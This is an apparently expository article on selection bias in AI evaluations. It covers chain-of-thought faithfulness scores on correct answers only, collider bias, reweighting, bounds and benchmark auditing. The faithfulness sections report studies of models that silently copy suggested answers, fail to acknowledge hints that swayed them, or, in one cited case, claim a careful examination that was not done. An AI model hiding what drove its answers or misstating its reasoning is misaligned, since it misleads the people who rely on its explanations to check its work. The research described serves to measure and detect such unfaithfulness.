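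### How much difficulty explains

Pan and Pan used the number of editable operations in a problem as a rough measure of its difficulty. They split the covariance into a part due to differences in the number of operations and a part among problems with the same number. For GLM-5.3, the first part accounts for 42.8% of the gap, or 3.1 of the 7.4 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it accounts for 21.9%, but with only 300 problems that estimate is too uncertain to interpret.

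The number of operations is an imperfect measure of difficulty. GLM-5.3's accuracy fell steadily from 75% with one operation to 30% with eleven, but its score on the intervention test fell from 92% with one to 32% with seven, then rose to 55% with eleven. When Pan and Pan grouped the same problems by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the grouping accounted for 26.6% of the gap rather than 42.8%. The 42.8% therefore describes these problems and is not an estimate of how much of the gap difficulty caused.

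Pan and Pan got a similar result with reweighting. To restore the original mix of operation counts, they gave more weight to correct answers at operation counts where GLM-5.3 was usually wrong. This lowered the score on correct answers from 58.1% to 56.4% or 55.5%, depending on how they estimated the weights. The score on all answers was 50.7%, so the correction removed only a quarter to a third of the gap. A researcher who had discarded the wrong answers could not have known how much of the gap remained.

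### No evidence of the shortcut route

The rest of the gap could come from shortcuts, from difficulty that the operation count misses, or from something else. The problems included a suggested answer, correct 72% of the time, that a model could copy instead of calculating. Pan and Pan's detector found no copying in the main runs. The experiment therefore shows selection bias but does not show that any of it came through the collider.

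The detector would have missed a model that silently copied a correct suggestion, because it flagged a response only if the answer matched the suggestion and either the reasoning mentioned the suggestion or the answer was wrong. As a further check, Pan and Pan compared DeepSeek-V4-Flash's intervention scores on problems with correct and incorrect suggestions. The scores were almost the same, at 53.8% and 55.4%, but copying in both groups could also produce that result.

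Pan and Pan could make some models take the shortcut. When they told DeepSeek-V4-Pro to rely on a stated value that was wrong, it did so on all 12 problems where they could tell whether it had. A correctness filter would discard these 12 clear shortcuts. In another small test, GLM-5.3 used a suggested answer on 5 of 50 problems. All five suggestions were correct, so the filter would keep those responses.

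They also compared the measured gaps with a simple shortcut model. It assumes that reasoning and shortcuts always give the right answer, that a problem with neither always goes wrong, and that the model passes the intervention test exactly when it relies on its reasoning. If r is the share of problems on which it does so and P is its accuracy, the score on correct answers is r / P, and the gap is

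Δ = r / P − r = r(1 − P) / P

For GLM-5.3, this predicts 47.7 points, but the actual figure is 7.4. Across the four models, the predictions are 6 to 12 times too large. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also passed the intervention test more often than it solved the original problems, which couldn't happen if relying on reasoning always gave the right answer. The simple model doesn't describe these runs, though a version that allows for mistakes in reasoning might fit better.

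In theory, the filter could reverse the ranking of two models. Pan and Pan describe one model that relies on its reasoning 45% of the time and another that does so 70% of the time. When only correct answers are counted, the first scores 50% and the second 31%, because the first nearly always has a shortcut as well and the second almost never does. But the example assumes that reasoning without a shortcut succeeds on only one problem in a thousand. When Pan and Pan raised that rate to one in ten, only 3 of the 39,999 hypothetical models they tried scored higher than the second model.

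### Results with other measures of faithfulness

People's judgments of faithfulness also differ between correct and wrong answers. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) analyzed 1,303 pieces of model reasoning that human annotators had labeled faithful or unfaithful.

| Answer | Faithful | Unfaithful | Share faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 682 | 107 | 86.4% |
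| Wrong | 281 | 233 | 54.7% |
| All | 963 | 340 | 73.9% |

Keeping only the correct answers would raise the score by 12.5 points, more than in any of the arithmetic runs. But Angdembay and colleagues think the annotators could probably see whether each answer was correct. Some of the difference may therefore come from annotators being more suspicious of reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

Keeping only correct answers would lower the score on another measure, the step-removal test. This test deletes one step at a time and measures how much the model's probability for its answer changes, on the theory that a faithful answer should depend on its steps. The averages and counts that Angdembay and colleagues report for two models work out to a score of about 0.27 for correct answers and 0.39 for wrong ones. They suggest that a model that really solved a problem can work out the answer again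 when a step is missing, so its reasoning looks unimportant. Among correct answers, the test tended to give higher scores to reasoning that people had labeled unfaithful than to reasoning they had labeled faithful.

Filtering for correct answers can also make tools for detecting unfaithful reasoning look better than they are. Angdembay and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate how unfaithful each piece of reasoning seemed. Given one unfaithful and one faithful example, it would rate the unfaithful one higher 83% of the time when both answers were correct, but only 68% of the time when both were wrong. The automatic metrics they tested did not do detectably better than chance on wrong answers. Anyone who evaluated these tools only on correct answers would miss this weakness, even though annotators found 69% of the unfaithful reasoning among the wrong answers.

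### Other selection rules in faithfulness studies

Only two of the 18 papers in Pan and Pan's review restrict a main analysis to correct answers, and both also include analyses without that restriction. Pan and Pan chose the papers to compare methods, so the count doesn't show how common the practice is. Several of the other papers select on something that is easy to confuse with correctness.

One such rule keeps questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, whether or not that answer is right. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) used it in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* because their test removes the information in a reasoning step from the model itself, then has the model answer without writing out any reasoning. If the two original answers differ, the model may have reached them in different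 ways, and the test would provide little evidence about the written reasoning.

The rule leaves out the questions on which writing out the reasoning changed the answer, where the reasoning most clearly mattered. This could affect a comparison that Tutek and colleagues make. On science questions from ARC-Challenge, removing a reasoning step from Llama-3-8B changed its answer in 40% of cases, while inserting a mistake into the written reasoning did so in only 16%. A mistake in the text is probably less likely to change the answer when the model reaches the same answer without writing anything, so the 16% figure might be higher if all questions were included.

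Other researchers keep only cases in which a hint changed the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) added hints, such as an answer suggested by the user, to multiple-choice questions and checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged them. Of 41,832 runs with 12 models, 10,276 qualified because the hint had changed the answer. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of qualifying cases.

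The question itself requires this selection, since a model can't admit to being influenced by a hint that had no influence. Young also points out that errors in the answer key don't affect this score. A correctness filter would discard right answers that a faulty key marks as wrong. It would also remove every case in which the model followed a wrong hint.

The hint rule can still complicate comparisons between models. A model may follow a hint because it is unsure of the answer or because it is easily swayed, so following the hint is also a collider. One model's score may come mostly from questions it found hard, and another's from questions it could have answered without the hint.

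### When to report a score on correct answers only

A correct-only score is appropriate when the claim is about correct answers. For example, someone who has already checked a solution may want to know whether the explanation is also sound before using it to teach. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where models reached the right answer to a Putnam mathematics competition problem by an illogical jump and presented it as proper reasoning. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried a single example and then claimed that a careful examination had ruled out all the others. Arcuschin and colleagues excluded wrong answers to avoid counting honest mistakes as unfaithful reasoning.

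Even then, the scores of different models may cover different problems. Of the 215 problems, Qwen 72B solved 41 and DeepSeek R1 solved 172, so R1's score probably includes many harder ones. Comparing two models only on problems that both solved would remove this difference, but it would also leave out the hardest problems. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a study of which reasoning steps matter most, avoided the issue. It used 10 problems that a model solved between 25% and 75% of the time and analyzed one correct and one wrong attempt at each, so the correct and wrong groups contained the same problems.

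A correct-only score is a poor guide for someone who reads a model's reasoning to catch its errors, because it leaves out all the errors. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every answer when the test allows it, and otherwise stating which answers the score covers. But for most questions in ordinary language, no program can calculate the right answer after an edit to the reasoning. Even in arithmetic, a pass is hard to interpret when the original answer was wrong, because the model may have followed the edited step or reached the new answer by luck.

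Including wrong answers doesn't separate faithfulness from ability either. Lanham and colleagues measured how much a model depends on its reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) adjusted that measure for the model's preference for certain answer options. The adjusted score correlated so closely with accuracy (R² = 0.74) that they doubted it measured faithfulness at all.

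## How to detect selection bias in an evaluation dataset

Selection biases some claims about failed questions or successful attacks but not others, as it does with faithfulness scores on correct answers. Anyone checking for bias therefore needs to decide which claim to check before looking at the data.

### The structural approach

Epidemiologists used the term "selection bias" for many problems, such as volunteers who differ from other people and patients who drop out of a study. Hernán and colleagues argued that these problems share one causal structure. In each, the analysis covers only cases with a particular value of a common effect of two variables. The first is the exposure (the suspected cause under study) or a cause of it, and the second is the outcome or a cause of it.

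For an evaluation dataset, this suggests three steps:

1. State the claim and its target population. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* separates the target population from the study sample and from the part of the sample that researchers analyze. In AI evaluation, these are the tasks the claim is about, the pool and the kept set. Bias can enter when a builder collects the pool as well as when a model filters it.
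2. Draw everything that affects whether an item is kept, including traits that nobody recorded.
3. Look for a path between the two variables in the claim on which arrows from both sides point into "kept". Analyzing only the kept items opens that path.

Suppose a researcher asks whether long questions make a new model fail more often. The filter model tended to fail long or ambiguous questions. Ambiguity also makes the new model fail, but length does not.

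```
question length ---> kept <--- ambiguity ---> new model fails
```

A short question in the filtered dataset was probably kept because it is ambiguous. The new model will therefore do worse on short questions than on long ones, and the researcher may conclude that length helps. If annotators have rated every question for ambiguity, the researcher can remove the bias that ambiguity introduces by comparing long and short questions with the same rating.

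Hernán and colleagues give a similar example about exercise and heart disease among firefighters. People who enjoy physical activity are more likely to become firefighters, as are people from certain family backgrounds. Family background also affects heart disease through childhood diet. Among firefighters, exercise and heart disease can then be associated even if exercise has no effect on heart disease. Researchers can fix this by comparing firefighters from similar backgrounds, but only if they collected data on family background. A dataset builder can likewise record the topic, source and clarity of every candidate question before running the filter. Nobody can confirm from the kept items alone that the causal graph includes every relevant cause.

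### COVID-19 testing and a measured case

Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, warned of collider bias in studies of hospital patients, volunteers and people who had been tested for the virus. According to *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, early testing data made health work look protective against severe COVID-19 because health workers took tests often for their jobs, while many other people got a test only when they were ill enough to go to hospital.

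An example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose 1,000 health workers and 1,000 other people catch the virus, and 5% of each group become severely ill. All the health workers get tested. In the other group, all the severely ill people get tested, but only 10% of those with mild cases do. Among those tested, 5% of health workers and 34% of the others are severely ill.

To measure the bias in a real study, researchers need data on the people left out. *Sensitivity analysis of selection bias* had such data for smoking and proctoscopy, an examination of the rectum. Smokers had 0.69 times the odds of having had the examination in the full dataset, and 0.76 times among people who consented to have their data linked to health insurance records, so the bias was small. The study calculated that the association would have changed sign only if smokers and people who had been examined were both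 much less willing to consent, with about 0.37 times the odds of everyone else or lower. The researchers considered this unlikely.

### Two types of selection bias

Lu and colleagues (2022) divided selection bias into two types, and *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* (Mathur and Shpitser, 2024) explains and extends this division. Type 1 bias means the estimate is wrong even for the selected sample. Type 2 bias means the effect in the selected sample differs from the effect in the target population. The total bias is the sum of the two.

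The false effect of question length is type 1, because length has no effect on the new model even within the kept set. For type 2, suppose a new prompt adds 20 points to a model's accuracy on questions that need long reasoning and nothing on the rest. If half of the pool and two-thirds of the kept set need long reasoning, the prompt adds 10 points on the pool and about 13 on the kept set. The 13-point estimate is correct for the kept set but too high for the pool.

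Type 2 bias arises from differences in effect and does not require a collider. *Using Negative Control Outcomes to Detect Selection Bias in Mendelian Randomization Studies* points out that ordinary causal graphs cannot formally represent these differences, so a researcher who looks only for open paths could miss them.

When comparing two prompts, evaluators can largely avoid type 1 bias by doing new runs of both on every kept question. The bias returns if they then discard some of those runs. Hernán and colleagues note that randomized trials have the same problem when patients drop out after treatment begins. If a long prompt makes a model run out of space on hard questions, and the evaluator drops the unfinished answers, the long prompt is scored mostly on easy questions and looks better than it is.

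Mathur and Shpitser found that Lu and colleagues' informal rules for identifying the two types of selection bias from a graph fail for some causal structures. They also identified a problem that arises when the treatment affects who is selected. In their example, a company wants to know whether flexible hours reduce sick days among its employees, but flexible hours also affect who stays. Comparing sick days with and without the program therefore mixes its effect on each person with its effect on who works there. Replacing the model used to filter a dataset likewise changes which questions a score on that dataset covers.

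### Checks that use the whole pool

The most direct check is to compare the kept items with the discarded ones. For any two recorded traits, the builder can use the counts to calculate the selection factor, which shows how far the screen shifted the odds ratio between them. This check can't cover unrecorded traits, and it needs a fixed pool of items, which live collection lacks.

Users of a published dataset often cannot reconstruct what its builders removed. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li audited ten widely reused benchmarks, most of them for recommendation, search or predicting missing links in a network. Seven excluded between 20% and 99.97% of the units they could have evaluated, and the original population was unavailable for the other three. Five had restrictions that their documentation did not fully describe. For one of these, the published rule produced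 a set that differed from the real one, and only 15% of the units across the two sets appeared in both. The released files alone may not show how the units were selected, since a random sample and a strict selection rule can produce the same files.

If models have been scored on the full pool, an evaluator can compare their rankings on the kept set with those on random subsets of the same size, matched on difficulty as in Li's study of MMLU-Pro. The evaluator should estimate difficulty from models outside the comparison, so that the same lucky answers do not affect both the matching and the scores. Unusually many ranking changes suggest that selection did more than make the test harder. The comparison does not identify the cause, which could be the filter model, a later human review or a trait that the matching left out.

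Finding wrong answer keys requires new labels. An evaluator can relabel a pool of items, apply the filter to it, and count the wrong keys before and after, as Guo did to produce the measurements behind ScreenAudit. With labels for the whole pool, the evaluator can also check whether the wrong keys that remain after filtering are concentrated in easy items or certain subjects. These results describe the filtering rule and not the published benchmark.

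### Checks that change the filter or its outputs

Rerunning the screen with a different filter model shows how much the kept set depends on the original model. Some of the difference will be due to chance, so the evaluator should also run the original model a second time. If the original model's two runs agree on 85% of the questions they keep, but it agrees with an equally accurate model on only 60%, the extra disagreement reflects differences between the models. But high agreement does not show that the answer keys are right.

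The replacement should keep the test about equally hard, because a change in difficulty could look like a change in bias. When Li compared panels concentrated in one model line with more varied panels, the average pass rates on the two kept sets differed by less than 0.6 points, so a harder test is unlikely to explain why models related to the concentrated panel scored lower.

Rescoring the filter model on new outputs shows how much of its low score was bad luck, but not why it still fails the remaining questions. Rerunning it with a different prompt format is a stricter test of which weaknesses persist, but it also changes the task. Neither rerun can restore questions that were removed because the model solved them by luck.

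### Negative controls

A negative control is a pair of variables that should be unrelated in the target population. If they are related in the sample, something about the sample is probably responsible. *Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* describes how Pirastu and colleagues examined genetic variants outside the sex chromosomes, which should not normally differ between men and women. Some did differ among participants in two large databases, 23andMe and UK Biobank. In 23andMe, the variants associated with being female tended to go with those for more education, while in UK Biobank the relation was the opposite, probably because the two projects attracted different kinds of people.

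Dataset builders can create a negative control by assigning a trait at random. For example, they could put common names in half of their arithmetic problems and rare names in the other half, regardless of how many steps each problem takes. If rare names and long problems are correlated in the kept set more than chance would explain, the filter must have caused the correlation. Someone who has only the kept set can also run this check, as long as the builder documented the random assignment.

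The absence of a correlation is weaker evidence. Names may not affect the filter model's failure rate, or names and problem length may each multiply that rate independently, which leaves the odds ratio unchanged. In either case, the filter could still have created correlations between other traits. WinoGrande's twin sentences were close to a built-in negative control because nearly every word appeared equally often with both answers before filtering. New associations between words and answers in the filtered set would suggest that the filter created them.

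### Smith and VanderWeele's bound

If nobody can score the discarded items, a sensitivity analysis can show how strong selection would have to be to change a conclusion. *Strategies to investigate and mitigate collider bias* describes a method by epidemiologists Smith and VanderWeele for binary outcomes, such as success or failure. The method calculates an upper limit on how far selection could have distorted the ratio of two success rates.

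Suppose a new prompt solves 45% of the kept questions and an old prompt solves 30%, a ratio of 1.5. The analyst imagines that the pool contains several kinds of question and chooses two numbers for each prompt:

- x is the prompt's success rate on the kind it handles best, divided by its rate on the kind it handles worst.
- y is the largest ratio between a kind's share of the kept set and its share of the discarded set. For the old prompt, the division goes the other way, with the discarded share on top.

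The two numbers give a factor for each prompt:

B = (x × y) / (x + y − 1)

The observed ratio can exceed the true ratio in the pool by at most a factor of B for the new prompt times B for the old one. The bound includes both values because selection can inflate the observed ratio by keeping too many questions that the new prompt handles well and by discarding too many that the old prompt handles well.

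If all four numbers are 1.5, each B is 1.125 and their product is 1.27. The true ratio is at least 1.5 / 1.27, or 1.18, so the new prompt is still better. If all four are 2, the product is 1.78 and the true ratio could be as low as 0.84, which would make the old prompt better. The bound describes the worst case, and the actual bias may be much smaller.

The method assumes that, within each kind of question, a prompt is as likely to solve a kept question as a discarded one. This assumption fails badly if the old prompt is scored on the same recorded answers that decided which questions to keep, because those answers are all wrong on the kept questions and all right on the discarded ones. Scoring it on fresh answers removes only part of this link between selection and success.

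Type 1 bias can also affect claims about the selected sample, so an analyst may want a bound for that sample. *Investigations of sharp bounds for causal effects under selection bias*, which builds on Smith and VanderWeele's work, notes that such bounds exist.

### Li's break-even threshold

Li offers a simpler calculation for the lead of one model over another. Let Δ be the lead on the kept items, Δ_U the lead on the discarded items and W the share of the pool that was discarded. The lead on the full pool is a weighted average:

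lead on the pool = (1 − W) × Δ + W × Δ_U = Δ − W × (Δ − Δ_U)

Call the difference in parentheses c. It is the amount by which the lead shrinks from the kept items to the discarded ones. The order of the models reverses if c is larger than

c* = |Δ| / W

Suppose model A leads model B by 3 points on a kept set that contains a quarter of the pool. B leads on the full pool if A's lead is lower on the discarded items than on the kept items by more than a threshold of 3 / 0.75, or 4 points. This means B has to lead by more than 1 point on the discarded items. If the filter had removed only a fifth of the pool, the threshold would be 15 points, and B would have to lead by more than 12 points on the discarded items.

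BigCodeBench-Hard keeps 148 of 1,140 tasks, so its W is 0.87. A 5-point lead on it would reverse on the full benchmark if the other model led by more than 0.75 points on the discarded tasks, which anyone can check by scoring those tasks. When a benchmark's discarded items are lost, a threshold this low means that a ranking on the kept set is weak evidence of the ranking on the full pool without further assumptions. If more than half of the pool is missing and nothing is known about it, even a model that solved every kept item while its rival solved none could be worse overall.

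The threshold is not an estimate of c, so the evaluator still has to judge whether a change that large is plausible. The threshold is exact only if Δ comes from the same items and scoring method as the claim about the pool, which may not be true of a difference copied from a leaderboard.

### A reversal on WN18RR

Li tested the threshold on WN18RR, a benchmark built from WordNet. WordNet is a database that groups English synonyms into sets and records how the sets are related, for example that a dog is a kind of canine. The model takes one set and a relation, then ranks all the candidates for the other set.

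WN18RR filters by a fixed rule instead of by model failures, and it includes 41,105 of the 112,199 synonym sets that have the relevant relations. The excluded sets are still in WordNet, so Li could train models on the larger network and see the effect of adding those sets back as candidates. The excluded sets made up 63% of the candidates for an average question.

One measure of success was AUC, which here is the share of wrong candidates that a model ranks below the right answer. Among the original candidates, the model DistMult led the model ConvE by 0.0057, so the threshold was 0.0057 / 0.634, or 0.0090. The difference between the models shifted by 0.0253 in ConvE's favor from the original candidates to the excluded ones, nearly three times the threshold. With all candidates included, ConvE led by 0.0104.

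This was the only reversal among 15 pairs of models, and Li did not adjust the confidence intervals for the number of pairs. It also depended on two choices:

| Analysis | Leader among original candidates | Leader among all candidates |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | DistMult, by 0.0057 | ConvE, by 0.0104 |
| AUC, excluded sets reweighted | DistMult, by 0.0057 | No clear leader (DistMult by 0.0034, interval includes zero) |
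| Mean reciprocal rank | DistMult, by 0.0146 | DistMult, by 0.0087 |

The reweighting gave the excluded sets the same mix of rare and well-connected entries as the original sets. The reversal then disappeared, so it depended on how many rarely connected sets the target population contained. Mean reciprocal rank averages one divided by the position of the right answer, so a model scores well mainly by ranking the right answer near the top.

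Li also proves that no break-even threshold exists for mean reciprocal rank when a builder removes candidates within a question. A model can lead among the kept candidates and among the excluded ones, yet lose when they are combined. Suppose model A ranks one kept candidate above the right answer on one question and one excluded candidate above it on another. It averages 0.75 on the kept candidates, 0.75 on the excluded ones and 0.5 on all of them. Model B ranks the right answer first on the first question but ranks two kept and two excluded candidates above it on the second. It averages 0.67, 0.67 and 0.6. Most failure screens remove whole questions, and the threshold then works for any score that is an average over questions.

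### Finding faulty items from the pattern of answers

Statistical methods can help reviewers find faulty questions without relabeling the whole dataset, because stronger models should do better on a sound question. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) formalizes this idea by assuming that a model's total score captures everything about its ability. Under that assumption, models that get one question right should tend to get any other question right too. A question is therefore suspicious if models that get it right tend to do worse on the others.

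They ranked the questions in nine benchmarks this way and had experts review the 50 most suspicious in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 84% of the 50 were faulty. Many faults were in the grading rather than the answer key. On one GSM8K question, for instance, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The expert reviewing GSM8K also found 16 faulty questions that Vendrow and colleagues had missed.

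In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) apply a version of item response theory to 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Their formula is

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here P is the chance that a model of ability θ gives the answer in the key. As before, a and b are the item's discrimination and difficulty. The new parameter c is the chance for a very weak model, and d is the chance for an arbitrarily strong one. Land and Bikel fit the formula to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the fit with d = 0 is better, stronger models are less likely to give the answer in the key, and the method flags the item.

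Of the 200 items with the strongest signal, 95% had wrong labels. Across all 874 flagged items, 81% had either a wrong label or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. But these figures come from an AI judge, GPT-5.4, which weighed arguments from models on both sides, and Land and Bikel found that it sometimes endorsed a label too readily. A much simpler method is to count how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key. Of the 200 items this method ranked highest, 91.5% had wrong labels.

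Both methods need results from many models. In Land and Bikel's tests, precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with 7. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, because models that share training data and design add less information.

Both methods also assume that one ability explains the scores. If the models best at chemistry are worse at law, a sound law question in a chemistry-heavy test can look faulty. Even when one ability does explain the scores, a tempting wrong answer can trigger a flag, as probably happened with the six GPQA Diamond questions. Land and Bikel therefore treat a flag as a reason for review, not a correction.

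Failure screens create two more problems. If every model fails a question, its results cannot be correlated with anything. Land and Bikel had to set aside 27 such questions and inspect them by hand, but a strict screen can produce a whole dataset of them. And if many of the surviving questions have wrong answer keys, the total score partly measures how often a model's answers match those wrong keys, so the sound questions could look suspicious instead. Estimating the models' abilities from the full pool or from another test would reduce this second problem.

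Reading the questions themselves avoids both difficulties. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used AI judges to check multiple-choice questions against 19 rules that educators use, such as having only one right answer. Removing questions that broke several rules changed the ranking of models more than removing random questions did. The best judge agreed with human annotators on only 82% of decisions about benchmark questions, while a judge that called every question flawless would have agreed on 74%.

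Reviewing only flagged items is also a form of selection. About 710 of the 874 items that Land and Bikel's method flagged have a wrong or debatable label. At a rate of 3%, the roughly 18,300 others contain about 550 more. To estimate the error rate of a whole benchmark, reviewers also need to check a random sample of the unflagged items.

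## How to correct for selection, and when correction is impossible

Scaling up a random sample of unflagged items is a simple case of inverse probability weighting. An analyst weights each kept item by one over its selection probability, so that it also represents similar items that the selection removed.

The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) illustrates the method with an imaginary trial of whether eating wasabi affects the risk of death. Half of the 60 participants eat wasabi. Seventeen people die in each half, so wasabi makes no difference. But many participants, especially those who have heart disease or eat wasabi, drop out before the researchers can record whether they die.

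| Group | People | Stayed | Deaths among those who stayed | Weight | Weighted deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasabi, heart disease | 20 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| Wasabi, no heart disease | 10 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| No wasabi, heart disease | 20 | 12 | 9 | 1.67 | 15 |
| No wasabi, no heart disease | 10 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Among the people who stayed, 4 of 9 wasabi eaters died, compared with 11 of 22 others, so wasabi appears to reduce the risk of death by 11%. After weighting, the death rate is 17 in 30 in both groups.

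Correcting for selection by weighting depends on three conditions. First, among people with the same recorded traits, those who stayed and those who left must have the same average outcome. Nobody can test this from the data. Second, every kind of person must have had some chance of staying, a requirement called positivity. Third, it must make sense to imagine the study without dropouts. This condition fails if a study of Alzheimer's disease treats deaths from other causes as dropouts, because the weighted results would describe people who can't die of anything else. AI evaluators can meet the third condition more easily because they can put a discarded question back in the dataset.

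In the wasabi trial, comparing people with the same heart health would also remove the bias. Hernán and colleagues show that such comparisons fail if the treatment affects the trait being held fixed. For example, an evaluator might try two prompts on random halves of a question set, after which reviewers discard unclear responses. Clarity depends on both the prompt and the difficulty of the question. If one prompt usually produces less clear responses, its responses will tend to be to easier questions than equally clear responses from the other prompt, which makes it look better than it is. The evaluator can avoid this by weighting each response by the inverse of its chance of being kept, given its prompt and clarity.

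### Why weighting fails after a strict failure screen

Suppose a filter model fails 2,000 of 10,000 items and the builder keeps only those. The 8,000 items it passed had no chance of being kept, so positivity fails and no weighting of the kept items can represent them. If a new model scores 30% on the kept items, its score on all 10,000 could be anywhere from 6% to 86%. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* makes the same point about fixed eligibility rules, which also give some units no chance of being included.

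Weighting by subject can restore the original mix of subjects, but it doesn't correct for the filter keeping harder questions within each subject. Suppose a pool has 5,000 physics and 5,000 history questions, and the filter keeps only those that a filter model fails, which are 1,500 in physics and 500 in history. Because some questions from each subject remain, weights of 3.3 and 10 restore the even split. But if a new model scores 30% on the kept questions in each subject, its weighted score is still 30%. This correction works only if, within each subject, the questions the filter model failed are no harder for the new model than the ones the filter model passed, which is rarely true. Pan and Pan weighted correct answers by operation count in their faithfulness tests, and this closed only part of the gap.

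The builder can correct for this selection by keeping a random sample of the passed items. In this example, the builder keeps all 2,000 failures and a random 10% of the passes. The new model scores 30% on the failures and 95% on the sampled passes.

| Filter model's result | Items in pool | Items kept | Weight | New model's correct answers | Weighted correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 600 | 600 |
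| Passed | 8,000 | 800 | 10 | 760 | 7,600 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,800 | | 1,360 (48.6%) | 8,200 (82%) |

The raw score of 48.6% depends on how many passes the builder chose to keep, so it measures performance on neither the hard items nor the pool. The weighted score estimates performance on the pool, and the builder can still report the 30% as a score on hard items. The same weighting also removes false correlations. In the earlier example of a thousand questions, keeping 25 of the 250 solved questions and counting each ten times would bring the correlation between long reasoning and rare vocabulary from −0.5 back to zero.

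A small sample of passes makes the weighted score less precise. With 800 passes, the 82% has a margin of error of about 1.1 points. With 80, the margin would be 3.8 points, and each passed item the new model got wrong would lower its score by one point.

Large weights made an estimate unstable in one medical study. *Observed Clinical and Operational Factors Are Associated with Biomarker Test Utilization* examines patients tested for respiratory viruses, only some of whom had a blood test called CK-MB, and weights the cases with that test to represent all the cases. The largest weight was about 36, and the 4,608 weighted cases carried only as much information as 1,363 equally weighted ones. Weighting raised the estimated positivity rate from 8.0% to 11.1%, but capping the most extreme 1% of weights at each end brought it back down to 8.6%.

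Those researchers had to estimate each patient's chance of having the test, but a benchmark builder sets the sampling rates and so can avoid very large weights. For example, a builder who filters with a panel of models could keep half of the questions that a bare majority solved and a twentieth of those that every model solved. The builder must choose questions at random within each group and publish each group's rate.

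### Case-control sampling of attacks

Red-team organizers can use a similar design, called a case-control study in epidemiology, when they have too many failed attacks to store or label. Epidemiologists recruit people who have a disease (the cases) and a sample of people who don't (the controls).

In the earlier red-team example, attack style A succeeded in 40 of 800 attempts and style B in 30 of 200. The organizers now keep every success and a random tenth of the failures.

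| Style | Successes | All failures | Sampled failures | True success rate | Success rate in sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 760 | 76 | 5% | 34% |
| B | 30 | 170 | 17 | 15% | 64% |

The odds ratio for style B compared with style A is (30 × 760) / (40 × 170), or 3.35. In the sample it is (30 × 76) / (40 × 17), which is also 3.35, because the sampling divides the top and bottom by ten. The success rates are far too high in the sample, and their ratio falls from 3 to 1.9. Discarding 90% of the failures also widens the 95% interval for the odds ratio from about 2.0–5.5 to 1.7–6.8.

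If we know that the organizers kept one failure in ten, we can multiply the sampled failures by ten to recover the success rates. In medical studies, this sampling fraction is generally unknown, as *Excess Relative Risk as an Effect Measure in Case-Control Studies* notes. Bareinboim and Pearl (2011) report in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* that knowing how common each exposure is in the population is also enough to recover the rates. In our example, suppose we know that testers tried style A four times as often as style B. If each sampled failure stands for k failures, then 40 + 76k = 4(30 + 17k), so k = 10.

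The chance of keeping a failure must not depend on the style of attack. If the organizers kept 20% of style B's failures but only 10% of style A's, the odds ratio would drop to 1.7. This could easily happen if they kept the failures that looked most interesting.

A case-control sample can also create false associations between traits that both affect the outcome. Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010), in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling*, give an example in which sex and listening to loud music are unrelated in the population, but both affect hearing loss. Selecting people by whether they have hearing loss can make the two traits associated in the sample. If the outcome is rare, the controls alone give roughly the right answer, because people without the outcome make up most of the population. Similarly, a researcher who wants to know which traits testers tend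 to combine can look at the sampled failures alone, since 93% of all attempts failed. To include the successes as well, the researcher would need to weight the two groups.

### What selected data can recover

Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014), in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference*, prove when selected data are enough to recover a quantity such as a model's success rate on questions with a given trait. Let X be the trait, Y the model's result and S whether a question is kept. The success rate P(Y | X) is recoverable from the kept questions alone if and only if S is independent of Y given X. This means that, among questions with the same trait, the model must succeed equally often on the kept and discarded ones.

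If the condition fails, a larger dataset or a better statistical method won't help without further assumptions. Suppose a model solves half the questions in a pool, and the builder keeps 30% of those it solves and 90% of those it fails. The model scores 25% on the kept set. A model that solves a quarter of the questions in another pool would also score 25% if the builder kept questions at random, and nothing in the two kept sets would distinguish these cases.

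Information about the whole pool can make recovery possible. Suppose C is another recorded trait, such as ambiguity, and keeping is independent of the model's result once X and C are fixed. Then

P(Y | X) = sum over C of P(Y | X, C, kept) × P(C | X)

The corrected score weights the success rate at each level of C in the kept set by that level's share of the pool. If a model correctly answers 80% of the clear questions and 40% of the ambiguous ones, and the kept set has equal numbers of both, its raw score is 60%. If only 10% of the pool is ambiguous, the corrected score is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40%, or 76%. The builder needs to publish only the share of ambiguous questions in the pool, not the discarded questions.

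This works only if ambiguity accounts for the whole link between whether a question is kept and the model's result on it. The kept set must also contain some questions at every level of C. If the filter kept only questions that the filter model failed, that model's own result cannot serve as C, because the kept set contains no questions it passed.

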